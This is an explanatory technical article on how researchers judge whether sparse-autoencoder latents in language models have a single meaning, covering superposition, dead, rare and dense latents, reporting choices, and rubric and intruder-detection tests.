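# Judging whether sparse-autoencoder features are monosemantic when the true features are unknown

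## What it means to say a unit has one meaning, and why there is no answer key

A unit is monosemantic if it stands for a single thing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs, describe small parts of a network this way. Since 2023 they have mainly applied the term to the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second, wider model that they fit to the network's internal activity. If each unit stands for one thing, an analyst can see which units are active on a given text and tell roughly what the network is representing. By 2026 the claim that these units are monosemantic was familiar enough to serve as background. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, calls them "highly monosemantic" when it introduces the method.

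The claim that a unit has one meaning is hard to check because nobody has a list of the things a language model really represents. Evaluators have only the units, the texts on which they fire, and a choice of tests.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token it computes a series of vectors, layer by layer, and much of this computation happens in blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number for that token, called its activation. The neuron fires when its activation is clearly above zero. A unit is anything that takes one such value per token, whether it is a neuron or something researchers attach to the network afterwards. A feature is a property that the network itself is supposed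 to represent, such as the text being in French or a quotation having just opened.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature, and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. The paper acknowledges that this depends on what counts as one feature. Words in capital letters, for example, could be one feature or several, such as abbreviations, shouting and constants in Python code. Some neurons are polysemantic however features are counted. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic study that made sparse autoencoders popular, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

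The usual explanation for such neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as follows for an activation vector **x** with *n* entries:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j$$

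Each **f**ⱼ is the direction of one feature, each coefficient *a*ⱼ is zero or positive, and *m* is much larger than *n*. The sum is sparse because nearly all the coefficients are zero on any one token. More than *n* directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so features interfere, but the interference does little harm when only a few features are present at a time. A single neuron is one entry of **x**, and it fires for many things because many features contribute to that entry.

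Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like a real case in Pythia, a family of open language models. Three neurons in the same layer all respond to the phrase "social security", and each also fires on unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers looked at.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the right token for A but splits its probability evenly among three tokens for the other features, so its average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln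 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, disputing that superposition causes most of the apparent mixtures of meanings. Cammarata reinterpreted the textbook example, a vision neuron that fires for cat faces and car fronts, as a detector of V shapes. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Cammarata's claim that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. They disagree at least as much about what counts as a single meaning as about the networks themselves.

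### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the sum above from the activations alone. Its encoder turns the activation vector **x** into a vector **z** that is usually much longer, and its decoder rebuilds the original from **z**:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

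Here σ is a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of **z** is a latent, a learned unit with its own activation on every token. The matching column of **W**_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and researchers hope that this column lines up with one of the **f**ⱼ. The researcher chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons.

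Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the researcher will trade for sparsity. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep a fixed number of the largest activations. A transcoder has the same two parts, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its latents therefore describe what the layer does to its input, whereas an SAE's latents describe what a set of activations contains.

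The need for such a substitute for neurons is less settled than it was in 2023. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs. Checking for one meaning is the same problem for either kind of unit.

The training loss does not measure whether a latent has one meaning. A latent that fires on a thousand tokens of Korean incurs the same sparsity penalty as one that fires just as strongly on five hundred tokens of Korean and five hundred of HTTP requests. The premise, as Korznikov and colleagues state it, is that optimising reconstruction and sparsity together will nevertheless yield directions that line up with the true features. This is plausible because, with only a few latents active per token, a badly aimed direction should make the reconstruction worse. But the premise can fail. *A Unified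 Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows latents from an SAE on the image model CLIP that achieve low reconstruction loss and still respond to what the paper regards as unrelated concepts. One fires on dishwashers, file cabinets and chests, and another on slot machines, scoreboards and televisions. The paper labels them "Various Boxes" and "Various Screens", and a more generous judge might well call each of those a single concept.

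Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric, like test loss in ordinary machine learning, that would show whether an SAE was working. They tried the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They ended up relying on a combination of manual inspection, firing rates, reconstruction loss and toy models with known answers. So somebody has to decide what to look for, and then look for each latent's single meaning after training.

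### Four readings of "monosemantic"

Researchers use "monosemantic" in at least four ways. Bricken and colleagues illustrate them in a detailed study of a latent for Arabic script, where they separately examine its specificity, sensitivity, downstream effect and recurrence in another model.

On the shared-concept reading, a unit is monosemantic if everything that activates it is an instance of one concept. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate one latent. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5, so whether the latent counts as monosemantic depends on whether weak activations are included.

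Under the predictive-description reading, a unit has one meaning if one short description lets an outsider predict when it fires and when it doesn't. The Arabic latent meets this standard less well. It doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fires instead, and its activity has a correlation of 0.74 with an automatic measure of Arabic script. This reading is laxer in another respect, because a description may contain an "or". "Korean text or HTTP requests" is short and could predict a unit's firing perfectly, but few people would call it one concept.

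On the single-effect reading, a unit is monosemantic if its activity has one kind of effect on the network's output. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic-script latent to zero and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. SAE training uses only activations, not their downstream effects, so this result is a different kind of evidence. A latent's effect on the output can still differ from what its activating inputs suggest, so *From Input to Output* (2026) interprets latents from both their inputs and their effects, and classifies the relation between the two interpretations as Equivalent, Shift or Break.

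The true-feature reading requires the unit to match one feature that the network really uses. It is the most ambitious reading and the only one that strictly needs an answer key. Bricken and colleagues offer indirect support for it. In a second network, trained from a different random start, they found a latent whose activations correlate at 0.91 with those of a latent in the first. But both networks learned from the same data, and a regularity in the data could produce the match. Bricken and colleagues are also agnostic on whether networks are composed of features at all or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, in which case a latent would have no true feature to match.

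A hypothetical latent shows how far the readings can diverge. Suppose it fires on 300 of the 1,000 month names in a sample of a million tokens, and on nothing else. It fires where a day of the month is likely to follow, as in the date at the head of a letter, but not in phrases like "last March". Whenever it fires, it raises the probability of the numbers 1 to 31. Suppose also, though no investigator could see this directly, that the network has one feature for "a day number comes next", and that this feature is equally active after "on the" in "on the 14th".

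The latent passes on the shared-concept reading, because all 300 of its firings fit the concept, and it also passes on the single-effect reading. It fails on the predictive-description reading because a language model given only the firing examples will probably describe it as "names of months", and that description wrongly predicts firing on 700 tokens. It fails on the true-feature reading because it captures only the part of the network's feature that falls on month names.

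Even the failed description, "names of months", can score well if the tester chooses easy comparisons. Only about 7 silent tokens in 10,000 are month names, so if the tester compares the 300 firing tokens with 300 silent ones drawn at random, the silent group will usually contain no months and the description will score close to perfect. If the tester fills the silent group with month names, the same description does no better than chance. Gurnee and colleagues describe this difficulty with a detector for politicians, which looks the same as a detector for people in general when it is tested against random tokens.

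### Reliability, validity and the resolution criterion

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users want to measure. The test of the month latent against random tokens is highly reliable, but it is not a valid test of whether the latent fires on months in general.

Agreement between judges is a form of reliability. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers who could not see each other's ratings scored the interpretations of 40 latents for plausibility on a five-point scale. Their ratings correlated at 0.865 and fell within one point of each other 92.5% of the time. That is strong agreement, but two experts from the same field may find the same wrong interpretation plausible.

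Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, study only reliability, which they reasonably call a precondition for any claim of validity, since a score that changes with the random choice of examples is not measuring a fixed property of the latent. But a reliable score can still be invalid. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that any repeatable function of the latents, however arbitrary, would pass a repeatability test. Chanin checks validity by building artificial activations from features known in advance and testing whether a score rises when an SAE recovers more of them. This works for several common benchmarks, but not for automated interpretability, the family of scores that bears most directly on meaning. Those scores depend on one language model describing a latent and another testing the description, and the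 artificial features have no meaning in natural language to describe.

A neuron can score well as a detector of one concept and still respond to others. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases that the neuron catches.) But in raw counts, paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were section titles, which were too rare among the non-title tokens to affect the score much. The researchers add that some neurons do appear monosemantic, but that this is extremely difficult to prove. To prove that a neuron responds only to French, for example, one would have to define French and then rule out every rare input that might also activate the neuron.

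A forecaster needs a yes or no answer. A forecasting question asks whether something will be true by some date, and its resolution criterion is the written rule that decides the answer. "Are these latents monosemantic?" contains no such rule. It needs a computable quantity and a cut-off, and researchers have not agreed on a quantity. Van der Ben and colleagues compare four scores, two of which have different zero points, so 0.5 is a fair correlation on their simulation score but chance level on their detection score. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists three further measures from other researchers and adds one of its own.

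Even after choosing a test, researchers must choose a cut-off for passing it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structure, scores 141 latents by showing a judge four examples that activate the latent and one that does not, and asking for the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. A latent counts as interpretable when the judge is right in at least half of the trials, but the study's released code also flags any latent that beats guessing at the 5% significance level. With 24 trials, the smallest number in the study, a latent needs nine right answers to be flagged and twelve to meet the stricter cut-off. The code flags 61 latents, or 43%, and the stricter cut-off can only lower that figure. With the same trials and the same judge, a question asking whether at least 40% of the latents "are interpretable"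 would resolve yes under the significance cut-off and could resolve no under the stricter one.

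## Deciding which units are counted: dead, rare and dense latents

The share of latents that pass also depends on which latents are counted, and researchers usually decide this before they score any. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 latents. On a large sample of text, 20,000 never fire (dead), 5,400 fire too seldom to give any test enough examples (rare), and 136 fire on more than a tenth of all tokens (dense). The researcher scores the remaining 40,000, and 32,000 pass. The share of monosemantic latents is then 80% of those scored, 70% of those that ever fire, and 49% of the whole dictionary. If the question is whether at least 60% of the latents are monosemantic, the answer is no when the whole dictionary is the denominator and yes otherwise.

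### Why latents die

A latent is dead if it never fires on a large sample of text. Dead latents tend to stay dead, because training adjusts a latent's encoder weights only through its effect on the reconstruction, and a latent that never fires has no effect. The sparsity penalty can kill a latent before it learns a useful direction, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced another cause to the network's activations. Before the nonlinearity, and with the biases still at zero, the value of latent *i* is

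$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

where **w**ᵢ holds the latent's encoder weights and **μ** is the average activation vector. The term with **μ** alone is the same for every token. Suppose one entry of **x** is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose weight on that entry happens to start at −0.01 sits about 10 below zero on every token and never fires. A latent that starts at +0.01 fires on everything. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that entry respond to the text at all.

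Simon and colleagues measure how lopsided the activations are by γ, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive the share of latents that start out stuck below zero:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *N* is the number of tokens in the check. With 100,000 tokens, *C* is about 4.26, so almost no latents are dead at γ = 1 and about 20% are dead at γ = 5. With ten million tokens, only about 15% of the same SAE's latents are dead at γ = 5, because a longer sample contains more extreme inputs, which activate a few more latents. The number of dead latents therefore depends partly on the sample.

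SAEs that keep only the *k* largest activations also have dead latents whose activations rise above zero but are never among the *k* largest. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the initial share of latents stuck below zero, and 0.89 with the share dead under the top-*k* rule.

### Reviving them, and what that does to the share

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them at four points in training. Each time, they found the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps (about 100 million activation vectors at their batch size). They pointed each dead latent at an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, and gave it small encoder weights so that it would fire only weakly at first. Other methods give dead latents a training signal directly. Ghost gradients pass the error back through a reconstruction that uses the dead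 latents, and AuxK adds a loss term for how well the dead latents reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

Researchers adopted some of these methods without fully understanding them. Anthropic found that a bug had been applying its ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Simon and colleagues point out that AuxK gives no signal to latents stuck below zero, so it helps least where the activations are most lopsided. They propose subtracting the mean activation before encoding. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with this centring.

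Death rates vary widely between models, so a figure from one is a poor guide to another. With the same SAE settings, Simon and colleagues got almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, the share fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. They could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, so a high death rate on a language model is now more a sign of a particular training set-up than something unavoidable.

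The share of dead latents also depends on the sparsity setting. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on Gemini text embeddings. When 64 latents were active per embedding, 29% of the dictionary was dead, compared with 4% when 256 were active. Adding an auxiliary loss to the SAE with 64 active latents cut the dead share to 0.4%, though the uncertainty over three training runs was larger than 0.4 percentage points.

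If dead latents are counted, a high death rate can be enough to show that most of a dictionary's latents are not monosemantic, before anyone reads an example. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, and called a latent dead if it was silent over ten million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the dictionary of one million, 35% in that of four million and 65% in that of 34 million. The largest dictionary still had the most living latents, nearly 12 million, but even if every one had been perfectly monosemantic, they would have made up only 35% of the dictionary.

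Excluding dead latents makes sense when the question is about the units an analyst will encounter, because an analyst who reads only active latents never sees the dead ones. But it can hide an improvement in training. Suppose a new method revives all 20,000 dead latents in the made-up dictionary, and half of them pass. The number of monosemantic latents rises from 32,000 to 42,000, and their share of the dictionary rises from 49% to 64%, but their share of the scored latents falls from 80% to 70%. The share of the whole dictionary is therefore the better measure of how well a training method uses the dictionary's capacity.

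Revival can also change the latents that were already alive, since they no longer have to represent features that the dead latents would have represented. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73. This is good evidence that dead latents reduce how many concepts the dictionary captures, at least on a model where most latents die.

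### Latents that almost never fire

Bricken and colleagues removed 460 of the 4,096 latents in their dictionary (11%) before scoring. Of these, 168 did not fire on any of 100 million examples, and 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million. A result for the "typical" latent in that study therefore describes only the other 89%.

They made the cut because many dictionaries had two separate groups of latents, which appeared as two humps in a histogram of firing rates on a logarithmic scale. In one dictionary, the lower hump lay around one firing in ten million tokens and the upper around one in 100,000. By their informal reading, almost all the latents in the upper hump were interpretable and almost none in the lower were. They concluded that the lower group, which they named the ultralow density cluster, appeared to be an artefact of SAE training. Longer training killed more of these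 latents, which suggests that many were already dying.

In a replication published alongside the study, Neel Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found no dead latents, but more than half of the dictionary fell into a cluster that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these latents had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The same direction appeared when Nanda retrained from other random starts. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something true about the network, but could not find a meaning for it.

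Four months later Anthropic offered an explanation for the shared direction. Some of the network's neurons are weakly active on all text. When a latent without a useful direction fires, training pushes it to fire less. Putting weight on those neurons can achieve this, because they then act like a negative bias. The same thing happens to every failed latent, so they all end up pointing the same way. On this account the direction is real, as Nanda thought, but the latents are still failures of training.

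This supports leaving the cluster out of a study of what successful latents mean, but it doesn't give a cut-off that works for other dictionaries. Nanda's cut-off of one in 10,000 would have removed the middle of the upper hump in the dictionary just described, where Bricken and colleagues found nearly everything interpretable. They also found rarer features as they enlarged the dictionary, so a fixed cut-off is likely to remove more good latents from a large dictionary than from a small one. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, fewer than 300 of the nearly 12 million living latents were active on an average token, so the average living latent fired less than once in about 39,000 tokens.

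The line between rare and dead latents is no firmer. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, found that many of the latents it had counted as dead do fire occasionally, but too rarely to be detected in the window it used. If a latent fires on one token in 20 million, and its firings are independent, it has a 61% chance of staying silent through 10 million tokens and a less than 1% chance through 100 million. Real firings come in bursts, because a document about a rare subject mentions it repeatedly, so both chances are higher in practice.

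### Latents that fire all the time

Dense latents are at the other extreme. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines them as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Few latents are this dense. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the study's figures imply about 105 out of roughly 16,000. Dense latents are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and researchers have disagreed about whether they are worth interpreting.

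Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the network or from SAE training. They removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the network's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Training for longer did not make dense latents go away.

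They also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A count of dense latents may therefore be about twice the number of quantities they represent.

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents into six classes with automatic tests:

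| Class | What the latents follow | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | When pushing the activations along the latent's direction changes the topic a judge sees, over 75% of changes go the intended way |
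| Nullspace | A part of the activations with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector's length lies in the ten directions with least effect on the output |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, begin with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
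| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

The researchers chose these cut-offs as reasonable for illustration and don't expect the tests to be perfect. Even so, they explained less than half of the dense latents.

Belonging to a class also does not show that a latent has a single meaning. Most PCA latents have no obvious interpretation, and the test shows only which direction they reconstruct. The nullspace latents look meaningless from the tokens that activate them, but the activity of one pair closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing that pair makes the model more certain. Such a pair could count as monosemantic on the single-effect reading but not on the shared-concept reading.

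One context-binding latent seems to follow facts about casinos in one text and healthcare in another, while its opposite follows the search for a buyer and then a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along these directions and asked a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge labelled 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. A rater could reasonably give this latent a clear, specific meaning after seeing examples from one document, but no meaning after seeing examples from many.

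Some evidence still supports the view that dense latents are artefacts. When Anthropic replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one that levels off for strong activations, the SAEs reconstructed better at the same sparsity, but they had many more high-frequency latents and were much harder to interpret. The number of dense latents therefore can't depend on the network alone. Activations that are not centred on zero can also produce dense latents, because the constant term that keeps some latents silent makes others fire on every input.

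An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, helps reconcile these findings. It reports that when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start, the individual dense latents change but together span much the same space. So the network probably does have signals that are present on a large share of tokens, and the SAE describes them along partly arbitrary axes. Sun and colleagues allow for this, and also suspect that some dense latents are just noisy mixtures of sparse features. On either account, when a dense latent fails a test for one meaning, the failure is real, but it is weak evidence about whether the network's own dense features each have a single meaning.

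*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposed adding a penalty to train dense latents away. One commenter objected that splitting these latents into less frequent ones could improve interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the network's features. The objection seems right given the retraining result, so a rise in the share of passing latents after such a change is weak evidence of progress.

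### Counting latents or counting firings

Dense latents hardly affect a share that counts every latent once. In the made-up dictionary they are 136 of 65,536 latents, or 0.2%, but they make up a large part of what an analyst sees on any given token. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that averaging interpretability over latents drawn uniformly can mislead because it doesn't penalise an SAE for latents that fire often and mean little.

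Suppose that about 20 dense and 40 ordinary latents fire on an average token of the made-up sample, and that the 5,400 rare latents add almost nothing. If passing doesn't depend on firing rate, 80% of the ordinary firings, or 32 per token, come from latents that passed. The share of all 60 firings that come from passing latents is then 53% if the 136 dense latents, which nobody scored, all count as failures, and 87% if they all count as passes.

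The result also depends on the assumed firing rates. If the 8,000 ordinary latents that failed each fire three times as often as those that passed, and ordinary latents still fire 40 times per token in total, then passing latents account for only about 23 of those 40 firings. Their share of all firings drops to 38%, though they still make up 80% of scored latents.

### What a report should state

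A reader can adjust for most of these choices if the report gives the activity floor, the density ceiling, the text sample, the weighting, and the number of latents on each side of every cutoff. The activity floor should be based on how many examples the test needs. If a test needs 50 examples of a latent firing and runs on ten million tokens, it can't score a latent that fires less than once per 200,000 tokens. A rule that skips latents with too few examples also sets an activity floor, even if the report doesn't call it one.

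A density ceiling of 10% is common but not special. Sun and colleagues found clusters of extra latents in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B at densities just above 5% and 10%, but not at 20% or 30%. Researchers should also report whether they count very weak activations as firing, since excluding them lowers every firing rate. They should name the text sample as well as give its length, because a latent for Korean will look dead on an English corpus.

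An adequate statement for the made-up dictionary might read as follows. On ten million tokens of a named corpus, counting any activation above zero as firing, 20,000 of the 65,536 latents never fired, 5,400 fired at least once but fewer than 50 times, and 136 dense latents fired on more than 10% of tokens. Of the remaining 40,000 ordinary latents, 32,000 passed, counting each latent once. On an average token, 20 dense and 40 ordinary latents fired, and 32 of those 40 had passed.

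## Judging a unit from its examples: human rubrics and odd-one-out tests

Once researchers have chosen which latents to count, they need to decide whether each has a single meaning. The most direct way is to show a judge the texts that activate a latent and see whether the texts have something in common. The judge can rate the texts on a rubric or try to pick out one that does not belong. Neither method tests whether a written description predicts new activations.

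### Rating the examples on a rubric

Two early rubrics, both from Anthropic, have since given way to tests with right and wrong answers. Bricken and colleagues made the first for their manual inspection of latents. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. For each unit, Jermyn looked at the texts that activated it and at the tokens it makes more likely to come next, formed an interpretation, and then gave points as follows:

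| What Jermyn rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted next tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether promoted tokens that don't fit are clearly separate from the rest in size of effect | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The rows add up to 15, but the maximum score is 14 because the one-point row applies only when the row above it gets less than full marks.

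Many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one when a rater sees only their strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn scored examples from different intervals separately. Across 412 scored intervals, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form even a hypothesis about the neuron. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, but called that threshold very subjective.

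A gap of 12 points is too large to explain by the rater's bias, even though Jermyn had helped write the rubric and may sometimes have guessed which units were neurons. But with only one rater, we can't tell how closely a second would have agreed. A high score also doesn't show that a latent has one meaning. A latent that fires on nouns of every kind could score 11 points even with zero for specificity. No row of the rubric deducts points for an "or" in the interpretation, so "Korean text or HTTP requests" could get full marks.

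Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus a description of a latent and roughly 1,000 texts that activate it, and had the model rate how well the description fit each text on a scale from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the description cleanly identified the activating text. A 2 meant it was loosely related to that text or fit the words nearby, a 1 meant the connection was vague or lay elsewhere in the passage, and a 0 meant there was no connection. The researchers also checked some of the ratings by hand.

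They did this for four latents, which they had named after the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For all four, the model rated the strongly activating texts as highly consistent with the description, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The researchers had picked these latents because they were easy to interpret, so the result shows only that some latents match their descriptions this well. In a more informative comparison of randomly drawn latents and neurons, the latents' activations fitted their descriptions significantly better than the neurons' did.

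The model's task was easier than prediction, because it was told that every text had activated the latent and only had to judge how well the text fit the description. The ratings also can't show that a description is too broad. The month latent described earlier would get a 3 on every firing under the description "names of months", because the month names that don't activate it would never be rated.

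### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, replaced ratings with a question that has a right answer. They adapted it from a test of topic models, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. They wanted to do without written explanations because a score based on one depends on how the researcher prompts the explainer, and because a latent's meaning may be clear to a person and still hard to put into a short sentence. By their definition, a latent is interpretable if a person can tell the examples that activate it from those that don't. The test runs as follows:

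1. Run the network on a large body of text, record where the latent fires, and sort the firings by strength into ten groups of equal size (deciles).
2. Choose one decile and draw four extracts from it, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens highlighted.
3. Draw a fifth extract, the intruder, from texts that activate other latents but not this one. Highlight random tokens in it, about as many as in the other four.
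4. Show the judge all five as a numbered list and ask which is the intruder.
5. Repeat with fresh extracts and other deciles. The latent's score is the share of right answers, averaged over the deciles.

A judge who guesses is right 20% of the time.

The main results come from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small open language model. Paulo and Belrose did the human rating themselves. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average over 105 latents, and 78% when the extracts came from the strongest firings. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. In a preprint of the same name, Paulo and Belrose (2025) had reported a similar average of 65% over 56 latents.

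Paulo and Belrose then gave the same latents to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the humans' scores (0.85 in the preprint). Three other capable models agreed with the humans almost as well. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated with the humans' at just 0.52, so a weak judge can make a good dictionary look meaningless. The humans mostly scored the latents higher than Claude did, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that Claude wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

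There is less evidence that human raters agree with each other. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.87 over 40 latents, but each latent had only three to five sets of extracts, too few for a precise score. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's, so the raters may be less interchangeable than the 0.87 suggests. They also saw the same latents repeatedly and could have learned a latent's meaning from earlier sets, though they mixed the order of the latents to limit this. Both raters had helped design the test, and people who had never worked with SAEs might well do worse.

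Even with a perfect judge, a high score is weaker evidence of a single meaning than it looks. Suppose a latent fires equally often on Korean text and on HTTP requests, and the intruder is ordinary English prose. The judge looks for the extract that resembles none of the others. In one set out of eight, all four activating extracts have the same meaning, and in three out of eight they split two and two. The intruder stands alone in both cases. In the remaining half of the sets they split three and one, so two extracts stand alone and the judge has to guess between them. The expected accuracy is

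$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{3}{8} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

This latent clearly has two meanings, but it would score 11 percentage points above the average real latent. If HTTP requests made up only a tenth of its firings, its expected accuracy would be 85%, which would put it in the top third. Both versions would pass a 50% cut-off like the one in the Boltz-1 protein study.

### Strong firings and weak firings

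The intruder test can also miss a change in meaning between strong and weak activations, because it draws all four activating extracts in a set from one decile. If a latent fired strongly on Korean and weakly on HTTP requests, each set would contain only one of the two meanings, so a good judge would get nearly every set right and the latent would score very high despite having two unrelated meanings.

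Paulo and Belrose ran a second test that can detect such changes. All five extracts activate the same latent, but four come from one decile and the intruder comes from another. If the latent stands for one thing that is either present or absent, weak and strong examples should look alike, and the judge should do no better than chance (20%). If it stands for one thing that comes in degrees, such as how formal a text is, the judge should find distant deciles easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and its accuracy shouldn't depend on whether the intruder is weaker or stronger than the other four.

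Llama 3.1 70B judged extracts from 3,700 latents. It identified the intruder 51% of the time when the other four extracts came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest. When the four came from a weak decile, it essentially never beat chance, and with a strong example as the intruder it was right only about 13% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both binary (present or absent) and monosemantic, because such latents would have kept the accuracy near 20%. The 51% average doesn't quite prove this by itself, since it would be the same if 61% of the latents were at chance and the judge were always right on the others. But even with intruders that don't activate the latent at all, the human raters were right only 78% of the time among the strongest firings, and the models tended to do worse. If the judge reached 78% on the latents that were not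 binary and monosemantic, at most 47% of the latents could be at chance. So the conclusion holds, though by a smaller margin than one might expect from the gap between 20% and 51%.

It rules out only that the latent is both binary and monosemantic. A latent could fail that description because it has several meanings, or because it has one meaning that comes in degrees. The lopsided results count against degrees of a single meaning as the usual explanation. They fit better with latents whose strong firings resemble one another while their weak firings are a mixture. A weak example would then stand out among four similar strong ones, but a strong example among four assorted weak ones would look typical, and the judge would pick a stranger one.

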